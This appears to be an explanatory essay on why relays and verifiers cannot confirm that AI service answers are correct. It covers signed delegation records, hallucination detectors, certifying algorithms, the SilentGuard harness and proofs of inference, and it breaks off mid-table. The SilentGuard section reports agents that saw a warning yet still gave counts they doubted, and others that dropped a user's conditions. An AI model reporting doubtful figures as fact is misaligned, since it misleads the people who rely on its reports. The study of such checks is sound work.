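*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) considers agents that pass work to agents run by other companies. After an incident, an investigator may want to know which company released a certain output, and whether the company before it in the chain had delegated the task. In the paper's design, the software that hosts an agent signs a hash of each output with a key that the model cannot access.

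Three record formats for delegations differ in who has to sign. In the two simpler ones, only the company that receives a task signs the record, so a thief with that company's key could claim that any other company had assigned the task. In the third, both companies have to sign, so one stolen key is not enough to forge that claim.

Liu and Yu then tried to get altered records past their verifier. They inserted a record that did not belong to the chain, cut one out of the middle, moved one to a different chain, changed an early record after later ones depended on it, or attached more subtasks than the rules allowed. The verifier accepted none of the 27,000 altered records, which comprised 1,000 for each of 27 combinations of format, attack and test mode. They describe this as a check on their code, not a measure of security. If the cryptography is sound, an accepted record would have meant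 that the program had omitted a check or got one wrong.

The result does not show whether the outputs were true. The verifier checks an output by computing its hash and comparing that with the hash in the signed record, without using the invoice's true total. Suppose the service signs an answer with a total of 1840.00, and a clerk corrects it to 1480.00 before it reaches the verifier. The verifier will reject the correct total, although it would have accepted the wrong one. A test of how the verifier handles false answers would need unaltered records of false answers, and the verifier should accept all of them.

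The same applies to a more realistic trial, in which a Llama 3.1 model wrote the output for 30 delegated tasks. All 30 passed verification with the two-signature format. Liu and Yu's design does not cover the quality of the model's output, so these results show only that the signing worked on text from a real model.

### The faults a relay does stop

AGNT2's design deals well with many problems that callers would have to handle themselves without a relay. If a service crashes, the caller gets its money back and can try another service. A service earns nothing for a malformed answer. The hashes expose an answer that someone has altered in transit or swapped with the answer to another request. The ledger rejects a response unless the full answer is in the data store and matches the signed hash, so a service can't collect the fee for an answer that nobody can retrieve.

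These protections take little computing time. A Sello receipt takes a service about 0.45 milliseconds of processing and occupies 467 bytes. In the 30-task trial, signing and verification with two signatures raised the average time per task from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds. Most of the time per task went on the model writing its answer.

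## Why can a relay not tell that an answer is wrong?

A relay lets the wrong commodity price and the wrong invoice total through for different reasons. No relay can check the price, however good its software is, because the information it would need is in none of the messages it handles. The relay doesn't catch the wrong total because it has no software that can read invoices. Engineers could build relays with that software, since the invoice is in the request.

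### Missing facts

Suppose a program asks for the current price of copper and the service returns 9,412 dollars per tonne. That may be the price on the exchange. Or the exchange price may be 9,142, and the service has swapped two digits. The relay receives the same question, figure and valid signature at the same moment in both cases. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The relay's verdict depends only on the messages it has received.
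2. The same messages can occur when the price is right and when it is wrong.
3. So the relay reaches the same verdict in both cases. If it accepts the right price, it also accepts the wrong one.

Analyzing the message more carefully doesn't help, because it is the same whether the price is right or wrong. A longer memory doesn't help either if the earlier messages are also the same in both cases. If the relay decides partly at random, it still accepts the price with the same probability in both cases.

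The argument fails if either premise is false. The first premise is false for a relay with its own data feed from the exchange. The second is false for the invoice, because the messages include the invoice itself, and that same page could not show a total of 1,840.00 in any possible case.

This conclusion rules out a guarantee that a relay will always decide correctly, but a relay can still be right most of the time. If a service quotes the right price 98% of the time, a relay that accepts every quote makes the right decision 98% of the time, though it cannot tell which quotes are wrong.

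### The formal version

He and Yu prove a version of this for groups of AI validators that vote on a proposed change to a computer system. Each validator signs a vote to endorse, reject or abstain. A rule then accepts or refuses the change based on a record of identities, signatures, hashes and votes. The record does not include V(x, s), which equals 1 if the change *x* is actually valid in situation *s* and 0 if not.

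Their Theorem 5.2 covers any rule that uses only such a record and accepts at least one possible record. If nothing limits the mistakes that validators make, there is an invalid change, and a pattern of mistakes, for which the rule accepts the invalid change with probability one. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any record that the rule accepts. There must be one, or the rule would never approve anything.
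2. Describe two situations that both produce this record. The change is valid in one and invalid in the other. This is possible because the record contains no proof of validity.
3. The rule has the same input in both situations, so it accepts in both.
4. Assume that in the invalid situation the validators always cast exactly the votes in the record. Nothing has limited their mistakes, so this assumption is allowed, and the rule always accepts the invalid change.

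A relay that examines one signed answer is roughly equivalent to a single validator. It receives the answer's text as well as the hash, but the proof still applies as long as that text could be either right or wrong.

Theorem 5.4 turns the result around. A rule that uses only such signals can guarantee validity in every case only if the designer assumes at least one of four kinds of *grounding*, meaning some connection to the truth:

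- **A deterministic validity oracle** is a program that always computes the right verdict. For the copper price, it might look up the trade in the exchange's official records.
- **A trusted verifier** is a party whose judgment the system accepts, such as an auditor.
- **A bounded false-endorsement distribution** is a justified limit on how many rule-abiding validators will endorse the same invalid change. He and Yu derive their voting thresholds from such a limit.
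- **Independently justified semantic evidence** is material that rules out the wrong interpretation. A price record signed by the exchange would do this, as would an answer that carries its own proof.

Unlike the others, the third kind only limits the risk of accepting a wrong answer and never identifies one. Somebody has to measure that risk first, and He and Yu warn that a few hundred test cases cannot support a claim that it is one in a million.

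Theorem 5.4 adds less to Theorem 5.2 than its wording suggests. Its proof assumes that when none of the four kinds is present, the record can still be interpreted in two opposite ways. The fourth kind is broad enough to include almost anything that could decide between those interpretations, so the list is complete nearly by definition. The list still provides useful questions to ask anyone who says that a relay or a committee guarantees correct answers.

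He and Yu also use the term *conventional external validity* for what ordinary checks establish, which is that the signed votes are well formed, come from different validators, reach the required number and refer to the same hash. A sidecar's signature, hash and schema checks are of the same kind.

### Missing ability

These theorems don't cover the invoice. Both sidecars handle the page on which the supplier printed 1,480.00, so the correct total is available to them. But extracting the total from that page is the job the caller gave the service. To check the answer, a relay would have to do that job again or have a test that takes less work.

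AGNT2's sidecar can do neither. The same container runs beside language models, data pipelines and pricing services, so it contains nothing specific to invoices. Ruan and Zhang allow it less than one millisecond of processor time per call, at up to about 10,000 incoming calls per second on each machine. A language model typically takes several hundred times as long to respond, so a sidecar that ran a comparable model on every invoice would no longer be a lightweight relay.

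A relay can't tell that an answer is wrong because of its purpose and the cost of checking, not because a theorem rules it out. An engineer can put a model in a relay, and for some tasks ordinary software can run a test that takes little compute. Checking an answer isn't necessarily as hard as producing it. The limit could shift as models become cheaper.

Different parts of a system can also be unable to check the same answer for different reasons. AGNT2's ledger receives only 32-byte hashes of the request and the answer, and nobody can read a total from a hash. The ledger therefore lacks the facts it needs, even when the sidecar has them and lacks only the ability to check the answer. The ledger would have to fetch the invoice from the data store before it could check anything.

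Ruan and Zhang write that a service mesh, a relay that connects programs within one organization, "cannot verify result correctness". They say it works anyway because contracts and employment hold people to account. That accountability is missing between companies with conflicting interests. AGNT2 leaves the correctness of content out of scope for services whose output varies from run to run, which include most language models.

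### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar question before AI services existed. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which functions a communication network should perform for the programs that use it. Their *end-to-end argument* is that a network cannot fully provide some functions by itself, because performing them correctly requires information that only the programs at either end have. The network can offer a partial version, but only to improve performance.

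Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may return bad data, the software may garble the file while copying it, the processor or memory may glitch, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these five threats. The copying program still has to read the finished copy back from the disk, compute a *checksum* (a short number for detecting changes) and compare it with the checksum of the original. Once it does this, a more reliable network only reduces how often it has to copy the file again.

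"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT. Gateways between local networks used a checksum on every hop, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. AGNT2's hashes leave a similar gap. The sidecar computes the hash of the answer after the service has swapped the digits, so the hash can only detect later changes to the wrong figure, 1840.00.

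Delivery receipts had a related weakness. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications because it did not show whether the receiving program had acted on the message. Only that program could report that. A signed answer from an AI service does come from the program that did the work, but it is still the service's own account, and the service may not have detected its mistake.

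In file copying, the sending computer has the original file, so the two ends together can determine whether the copy is right. The accounting program is also at the end of a line, but it has no checksum of the correct total. Under the end-to-end argument, the check belongs at the ends, but the program there may be unable to carry it out.

The paper's banking example is closer to the invoice case. A bank's audits catch withdrawals from the wrong account as well as errors in the underlying database. Similarly, a company that compares its payments with its suppliers' statements each month would find the missing 360 euros whether the model, the relay or a clerk had caused the error, but only after it had paid.

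Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and see good reasons to do some checking along the way. If a network loses one message in a hundred, the chance that a long file arrives intact on the first attempt falls exponentially with its length. Chains of AI calls have the same problem. A relay that detects a malformed answer at step seven and repeats that call can avoid repeating the other nine steps, even though it does nothing about wrong totals.

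"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" advises care in deciding what counts as an end. In a telephone conversation, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, but someone playing back a recorded message cannot. A person who reads an AI service's answer may likewise query an odd figure, but a program that immediately uses the answer to pay an invoice will not. An answer sent to such a program therefore needs more checking before it arrives.

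### The test-oracle problem

Software testers need a *test oracle*, a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, explains that researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but generating inputs does not show whether the outputs are right. When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to check them.

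Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) defines a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output would take an extraordinary amount of time. The price is an example of the first case, because the relay has no oracle for it. The invoice is closer to the second. A person could read the total in seconds, but that is too much work for a relay that has to handle thousands of calls per second.

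Barr and colleagues define two properties that describe a relay's checks precisely. Let D be an oracle that accepts or rejects a behavior *a*, and let G be an imaginary oracle that is always right:

- D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

A schema check is complete if the schema allows every correct answer. It is not sound, because it also accepts wrong answers that fit the schema, such as 1840.00. A relay that rejected every answer would be sound but useless. It is hard to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting many correct ones.

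The survey also describes *implicit* oracles, which detect "obvious" faults such as crashes without a description of what the program should do. A relay's timeout is an implicit oracle.

Unlike relays, testers choose their inputs, so they can submit an invoice with a known total and check whether the service gets it right. This measures how good the service is in general, but not whether it read the next customer's invoice correctly.

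### Relays with a model of their own

An engineer can get around the lack of ability by giving the relay a model. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post from December 2025, presents HaluGate, a hallucination detector built into a gateway for language models. It has three stages:

1. A small classifier decides whether the request calls for facts. If someone asks for a poem, the gateway skips the check.
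2. A second model compares the answer with source material, such as the output of a tool, and marks the parts of the answer that the material doesn't support.
3. A third model examines each marked passage and classifies it as contradicted, unverifiable or supported after all. In the last case, it removes the mark.

In the post's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 meters tall, but the language model answers with 1950 and 500 meters. HaluGate marks both figures. Depending on its settings, the gateway then adds a warning, blocks the answer or only logs the problem. The full check adds a median of 76 milliseconds.

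On its own, the second stage misses nearly half of the hallucinated text, and about a third of what it flags is a false alarm. The third stage can remove false alarms, but it only checks passages already flagged, so it cannot recover what the second stage missed. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, the gateway's documentation, lists the detector as off by default and suggests the blocking mode for high-stakes applications.

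HaluGate also shows the missing-facts problem in working software. If a model gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 without calling a tool, the detector has nothing to compare the answer with, so the gateway labels it as unverified. When there is source material, the detector treats it as true. If a price service returns the wrong copper price and the model repeats it, nothing in the answer contradicts the source.

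A newer detector from the same project can process much longer documents. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on 337 long texts paired with answers. Half of the answers contained planted false passages. The newer detector found 55% of the false material, while an older type found 6%. The older detector had to truncate 95% of the texts to fit its limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so it lacked relevant facts that the caller had supplied.

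The newer detector still raised many false alarms. It had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.50, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. These figures imply that only about 46% of the material it flagged was false. The researchers planted the errors with a language model and labelled them automatically, so results on natural mistakes could differ.

On RAGTruth, a set of shorter answers labelled by people, the detector reached an F1 score of 77% at deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination. The score would probably be much lower in a service that is usually right, because about 43% of the answers in RAGTruth contain a hallucination. If the detector catches 77% of those and 77% of its flags are justified, it also flags about 17% of the good answers. In a service with 20 wrong answers per 1,000, a detector with those rates would flag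 about 15 of the wrong answers and about 170 correct ones, and someone would have to review all 185.

Making the check faster also makes it worse. Liu and colleagues let their detector stop partway through its 22 layers of computation. Stopping after layer 16 made it 1.4 times as fast and lowered its score on a validation set from 95.5% to 92.8%. Stopping after layer 6 made it more than three times as fast but lowered the score to 48.2%.

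A model that checks answers can itself return bad output. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the documentation for a software guardrail, describes a check that compares claims with reference documents the developer supplies. If the checking model returns malformed output, the guardrail reports `flagged=false`, with a confidence of zero and an error message in a separate field. A program that reads only the flag would treat a failed check as a pass.

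A relay with such a detector becomes a *verification agent*, which judges another service's answer, usually with its own AI model. The relay can then judge answers only as well as its model is accurate, and it still lacks the facts to check them against unless somebody supplies those facts.

### Flagging unusual answers

A relay can also look for anomalies without using a language model, since it handles many answers and can keep statistics. Suppose that a supplier's past invoices average 1,500 euros, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 250 euros. The relay flags any total more than three standard deviations from the average, which means anything below 750 or above 2,250 euros. It would treat some possible answers like this:

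| What happened | Total returned | Standard deviations from average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service lost the decimal point in 1480.00 | 148,000.00 | 586 | Yes |
| It swapped the first two digits | 4,180.00 | 10.7 | Yes |
| It swapped the second and third digits | 1,840.00 | 1.4 | No |
| It swapped the third and fourth digits | 1,408.00 | 0.4 | No |
| It returned the total of last month's invoice | 1,520.00 | 0.1 | No |
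| It correctly read an unusually large order | 6,200.00 | 18.8 | Yes, wrongly |

The rule is worth having because it takes almost no work to apply and catches the errors that would lose the most money on a single invoice. It might also have caught the 30-minute meeting that a model in Ray's tests entered as 180 minutes. But it could not separate a correct 1,840.00 from an incorrect one, because any rule that looks only at the returned totals lacks the facts needed to tell them apart. A tighter limit would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. To flag 1,840.00, the relay would have to flag everything more than about 1.3 standard deviations from the average. If the totals follow a bell curve, that includes nearly one correct invoice in five.

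Language models' errors are hard for such a rule to catch because they tend to be plausible. A service that cannot read a smudged total and guesses a typical amount will return something close to 1,500 euros, which the rule is least likely to flag. If a commodity's price suddenly crashes, the rule could even flag the correct price as abnormal and accept an outdated one.

Deliberate fraud is even harder to catch this way. An operator who adds 5% to every total would turn 1,480.00 into 1,554.00, well within the limits, and the inflated totals would gradually raise the average that the relay uses for comparison. Similarly, measured error rates can stop being valid once an adversary knows how the system was calibrated and chooses cases accordingly (He and Yu).

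## When can ordinary software check the answer?

For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than producing it. Building a conference timetable without clashes may take hours, but a short program can check a finished one for clashes almost instantly. A relay that has the request and such a program can reject a wrong answer without running an AI model or trusting the service. For many other tasks, a program can catch only some of the wrong answers.

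### Freivalds' test

A *matrix* is a rectangular grid of numbers. Suppose a caller asks a service to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the service returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that finds such errors without computing the product:

1. Choose a random list *r* of zeros and ones, one for each column.
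2. Multiply B by *r*, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Reject C if the outcomes of steps 2 and 3 differ.

There are four possible lists for this example:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Exposes the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Exposes the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses it |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses it |

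The test never rejects a correct product, and a wrong one fails for at least half of the lists, whatever its size. Suppose column *j* has a wrong entry, and pair up the lists that differ only in position *j*. Changing that position from 0 to 1 shifts the gap between the two outcomes, in the row of the wrong entry, by exactly the amount of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both lists in a pair.

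Each round with a fresh list at least halves the chance of missing an error, so twenty rounds miss one at most about once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, at about 3 million per round, compared with a billion for multiplying A by B using the schoolbook method. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Below 60 rows, twenty rounds would take more work than multiplying A by B again.

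Recomputing a random sample of entries would be much less effective. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so 60 million multiplications would recompute 60,000 of the million entries, and the sample would miss a single wrong entry 94% of the time. Freivalds' test is more likely to catch the error because each round combines about half of the columns.

The relay has to choose its lists after it receives the answer. If the service knew the relay would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column undetected. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) generalizes this condition by counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

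### Answers that come with evidence

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of *program checkers*. A program checker decides whether another program's output is right for one input, and it may run that program on other inputs to do so. The checker must almost always accept the output if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject it if the output is wrong. If the output is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may do either.

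In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) object that this theory allows very complicated checkers, which may have bugs of their own. They want the program to make checking easy. A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a *witness*, extra data that a simple checker can use to confirm that the answer is right.

Suppose a caller asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,480 and 1,840, the largest whole number that divides both. A certifying service returns 40 along with the witness (5, −4). The checker confirms that 40 divides both numbers and that 5 × 1,480 − 4 × 1,840 = 40. Any number that divides both 1,480 and 1,840 must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 40, so no common divisor can be larger. A service that wrongly answered 20 could not supply a witness, because adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of 1,480 and 1,840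 always gives a multiple of 40.

Witnesses can even prove that an answer is the best possible. If a route planner returns a route of 12 kilometers, a program with the map can confirm the length but not that every other route is at least as long. McConnell and colleagues' solution is to return a distance from the start for every junction. The checker then goes through the roads and confirms three things:

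- The start has distance 0.
- No road offers a shortcut, so the distance at its far end is at most the distance at its near end plus the road's length.
- Every other junction has a road leading to it for which those two figures are equal.

If all roads have a positive length, these conditions guarantee that every distance is the shortest possible.

The same paper describes a bug that led its authors to want such evidence. In 1991, the software library LEDA gained a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent the developers a network that the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossing lines. The algorithm was correct, but the code had a bug that took them days to find. They then changed the program to justify both "yes" and "no" answers. For a "no", it identifies a part of the network that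 matches one of two patterns known to be impossible to draw without crossing lines.

This protection does not depend on how the service found its answer, so it works for an AI model as well as for conventional code. But if the witness is faulty, the checker rejects even a correct answer. Certification can also slow a program down, by a factor of two to ten for the network test. The protection also relies on the checker being correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that in LEDA an error goes unnoticed only if the checker also accepts an invalid witness. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reduces that risk by proving mathematically that the checker is correct.

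### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof is a witness for a mathematical statement. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a statement and its proof. A relatively small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules. This check does not depend on how anyone found the proof.

This lets people accept mathematics from an AI model without trusting the model. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, 2026, announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready the next day. Checking the Lean version is mechanical and requires no knowledge of waves, so a relay could do it, though probably not within the millisecond that AGNT2 allows its sidecar.

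### Partial checks

Reading an invoice has no comparable witness. The service could return the position of the total on the page, which would help a person check it quickly, but software would still have to read the digits there.

A relay can instead test an *invariant*, a property that every correct answer must have. Suppose the invoice lists three items at 900.00, 480.00 and 100.00 euros, and the schema asks for these amounts and the total. The amounts must add up to the total. If the service returns the right items but gives the total as 1,840.00 instead of 1,480.00, the relay can detect the error by adding the items.

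Checking the sum does not catch a wrong supplier name, and it misses some wrong totals. If the service misreads 480.00 as 840.00 and adds up the items itself, it returns a total of 1,840.00, which matches the items it returned. If it overlooks the last item, it may return 1,380.00, which also matches. The check can also reject correct answers, for example when the invoice adds tax below the items and the schema has no field for tax.

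A *metamorphic relation* is a known link between the answers to related requests. The caller can test it without knowing the right answers. For example, an invoice should have the same total after its items are rearranged, and a copper price in euros should match the price in dollars at the current exchange rate. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but matching answers can both be wrong, as when a service correctly converts an outdated price.

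### SilentGuard

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) contains the most detailed test of such relations on AI agents. Its system, SilentGuard, is part of the *harness*, the code that carries out an agent's calls to outside services, so it sits roughly where a relay on the caller's side would. The services in the study are conventional databases, and the agent is the AI model.

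They first sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs, including databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers. They found three kinds of silent fault:

- **Ignored filter names.** When a request gave a filter a plausible but wrong name, 10 of the 15 APIs ignored the filter and reported success. One returned a count of 2,921,148 when the right answer was 4,225, which is 691 times too large.
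- **Ignored filter values.** When the name was right but the value had a typo, such as an impossible date, 3 of the 14 APIs tested dropped the filter.
- **Shortened pages.** When a request asked for more records per page than the API allows, 6 of 14 returned fewer without an error.

In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

SilentGuard's main check uses a metamorphic relation between counts. Suppose an agent asks how many samples passed quality control and come from tumors, and the answer is 60. The harness sends two more queries, one for samples that passed but do not come from tumors, and one for all samples that passed. If those return 90 and 150, the counts agree, because 60 + 90 = 150. An API that ignores the tumor filter returns 150 for all three queries and fails the check, because 150 + 150 does not equal 150. The harness sends two extra queries like these for each condition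 in the request.

Two simpler checks cover other cases. A *value swap* changes a filter's value and flags the result if the count stays the same; it caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. A *specification check* compares the request with the API's published list of parameters and stops the request if it uses an unlisted name. The specification check can't detect a typo in a value, but the count relation or the value swap flagged all 15 such typos the researchers tried, with no false alarms on the correct spellings.

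If a result fails, the harness repeats the call once. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the number before the agent sees it. The harness accepts only a count that has passed the check, and after two rejected answers it reports that the count cannot be determined.

### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 counting tasks with six types of planted fault. The percentages below are averages over the models:

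| What the harness did | Wrong | Right | No count given | Right when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Allowed "cannot be determined", with no check | 73.3 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 86.1 |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed a check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

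The warning alone did little to reduce wrong answers, although the agents noticed it. Their stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on tasks without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default. The tasks asked for a reply in the form `count=<n>`, which probably strengthened that habit. Once the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" as a reply, most agents no longer had to report a number they already doubted, and wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

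The permission had no effect without the warning, because the agents had no reason to doubt one count more than another. The prompt also cautioned that APIs can return wrong data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the permission from that of the caution. With this prompt, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models, whereas with SilentGuard it was at most 3.7% on any model.

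Stronger models had the same problem. Without a check, three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with a fault. A warning with permission lowered the rate to 2.3% for one of them, but the other two still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. SilentGuard reduced the rate to 1.4% or less for all three.

SilentGuard also suppressed most of the right answers in runs with a fault. Much of that loss probably came from a fault that made the API ignore the word "not". The agent's original count was usually right in those cases, but one of the harness's extra counts was wrong, so the sum failed. A failed sum shows that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not which one.

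Agents recovered far more often on nine real APIs, where the researchers had changed one filter name in the documentation. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The specification check alone did just as well. It shows the agent which names are valid, as do the closed lists that Li and colleagues added to schemas.

The count relation cannot expose an error that affects every query in the same way. After finalizing SilentGuard, the researchers wrote six new types of fault, and on these it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. In one type, the API also counted records containing related forms of the search term. Its counts still added up, so SilentGuard caught none of the errors. SilentGuard also caught at most 2.8% of wrong counts from an API built to return false counts that agree with each other. Only an independent source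 can expose such an API, as with the copper price.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

All these checks compare an answer with a written *specification*, a statement of what counts as correct. McConnell and colleagues divide it into a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must then meet. If either differs from what the caller intended, even a checker that works perfectly can accept a wrong answer.

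For example, a standard search for a number in a sorted list can prove that the number is absent by pointing to two neighboring entries, one smaller and one larger. Suppose a caller searches for 20 in the list 10, 40, 20, 30. The search reports that 20 is absent and points to 10 and 40. The checker accepts this because 20 lies between them. A sorted list was a precondition, but neither the search nor the checker tested whether the list was sorted.

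Dip and colleagues found a similar problem in their agents' queries. They re-examined 60 wrong answers from real APIs and found that the count relation would have caught 8. In 14 of the other 52 cases, the agent had dropped one of the user's two conditions. In the remaining 38, it had written a different query, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a field. Those 38 queries gave consistent counts but did not express what the user had asked.

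The same gap exists in formal mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean can't make that comparison because mathematicians stated the originals in ordinary language, so someone has to read both versions.

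A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that refutes the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing one counterexample, an "exotic" sphere. The accompanying papers also state that infinitely many such spheres exist, but the theorem that Lean accepted concerns only one, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out.

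A single word in the invoice schema can cause the problem. Suppose the company has already paid a 500-euro deposit, which the supplier mentions in a note under the total. The service returns 1,480.00 in the field `total`, the items add up, and the figure matches the page. But the accounting program treats `total` as the amount still owed, so the company pays 500 euros too much. A separate field for the amount due would prevent this, if whoever writes the schema thinks of deposits.

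## Does proof that the model ran as promised show that its answer is right?

No. A model can run exactly as promised and still misread an invoice. When software cannot check the answer itself, a caller can ask for evidence that the service did the agreed computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that such evidence supports as an equation:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the request, W is the weights that make up the model, and r is the *seed*, the number that determines any random choices. F is the procedure for running the model, and y is the output. For the invoice, x includes the scanned page and y is the answer with the total of 1,840.00. The equation has no term for the correct total. If the model swaps the digits on this page, F(W, x, r) still equals y, so a proof of the equation is valid even though the total is wrong.

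A service can support its claim that the model ran as promised by letting someone else repeat the computation, by running on a chip that attests to its software, or by supplying a cryptographic proof.

### Replaying one disputed step

Two parties who disagree about a long computation can settle the matter by repeating a tiny part of it. Suppose a service and a challenger have both run a computation of eight steps and kept a hash of the computer's state after each one. They agree on the starting state but not on the result. They then search for the first disagreement by *bisection*:

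1. They compare their hashes after step 4. These match, so the disagreement comes later.
2. They compare the hashes after step 6. These differ, so the disagreement is in step 5 or 6.
3. They compare the hashes after step 5. These match, so the disagreement is in step 6.
4. A contract on a blockchain takes the agreed state after step 5, carries out step 6 itself and rules for the party with the matching result.

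Each comparison halves the range, so a billion steps need about 30 comparisons. A *fraud proof* is evidence that lets a contract detect a false result in this way.

Ruan and Zhang plan to use fraud proofs for AGNT2's own ledger. The operator who puts messages in order publishes a hash of the ledger's new state, which stays provisional for an hour. During that hour, anyone can replay the messages. If a replay exposes a false state, the operator loses a deposit and the ledger reverses the settlement. Ruan and Zhang estimate that a watcher would need 8 to 12 minutes in the worst case. The scheme, which they have not yet built, works only if at least one honest party is watching.

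AGNT2's proofs cover the order of messages and payments for every service. If a service always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can also run it again on the stored request and compare the outputs. But the proofs don't cover the output of a language model whose *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness, is above zero. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. Above zero, it draws the next token at random, favoring the probable ones.

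Replay can fully show whether the payments are correct, because a payment is correct by definition if the software followed the ledger's rules. The same is true of a service that only runs a published formula. But the correct invoice total depends on what the supplier printed, so running the model as promised doesn't make its reading correct.

Replaying a language model also requires its weights, the full request and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a company that keeps its weights secret never have all three. Replay is therefore better suited to models with public weights, or to networks where several operators hold the same model and at least one is honest.

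### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the owner of the computer cannot read or alter. A caller can use one like this:

1. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The caller checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the agreed software and model.
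4. The caller encrypts the invoice so that only the protected area can read it.

AGNT2's signed statements also contain a fingerprint of the service's software, but the service's own sidecar signs it. Here the signature comes from a chip that the operator supposedly can't manipulate.

Privacy is a common reason to use these chips. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a way to keep data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The chip runs the model in the ordinary way, so the overhead is small compared with a cryptographic proof. Song objects that the caller now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its secret keys and its protection against leaks.

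The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it works properly. If the operator installs a faulty version and publishes its hash as the current one, the chip's signature will still be valid and the two hashes will still match.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

*Inference* means running a trained model to get an output. A cryptographic proof of inference lets a caller check the run without repeating it or trusting a chip. Designs differ, but the main steps are these:

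1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model, a fingerprint that fixes the weights.
2. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that every step has exactly one correct result.
3. While running the model, the provider records the intermediate results and commits to those as well.
4. A hash of the committed data determines a set of random checks, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones.
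5. The provider answers these checks, and the caller's software verifies the answers.

Checking random combinations of many numbers, as in Freivalds' test, exposes an error that spot checks would probably miss. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals only that the claim is true, so a company can keep its weights secret.

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for much smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Solberg published Sable, and Anthropic released FlashProve, which Pogorelec describes in detail in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

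| System | Model | Time to prove on one GPU | Size of proof | Time to check |
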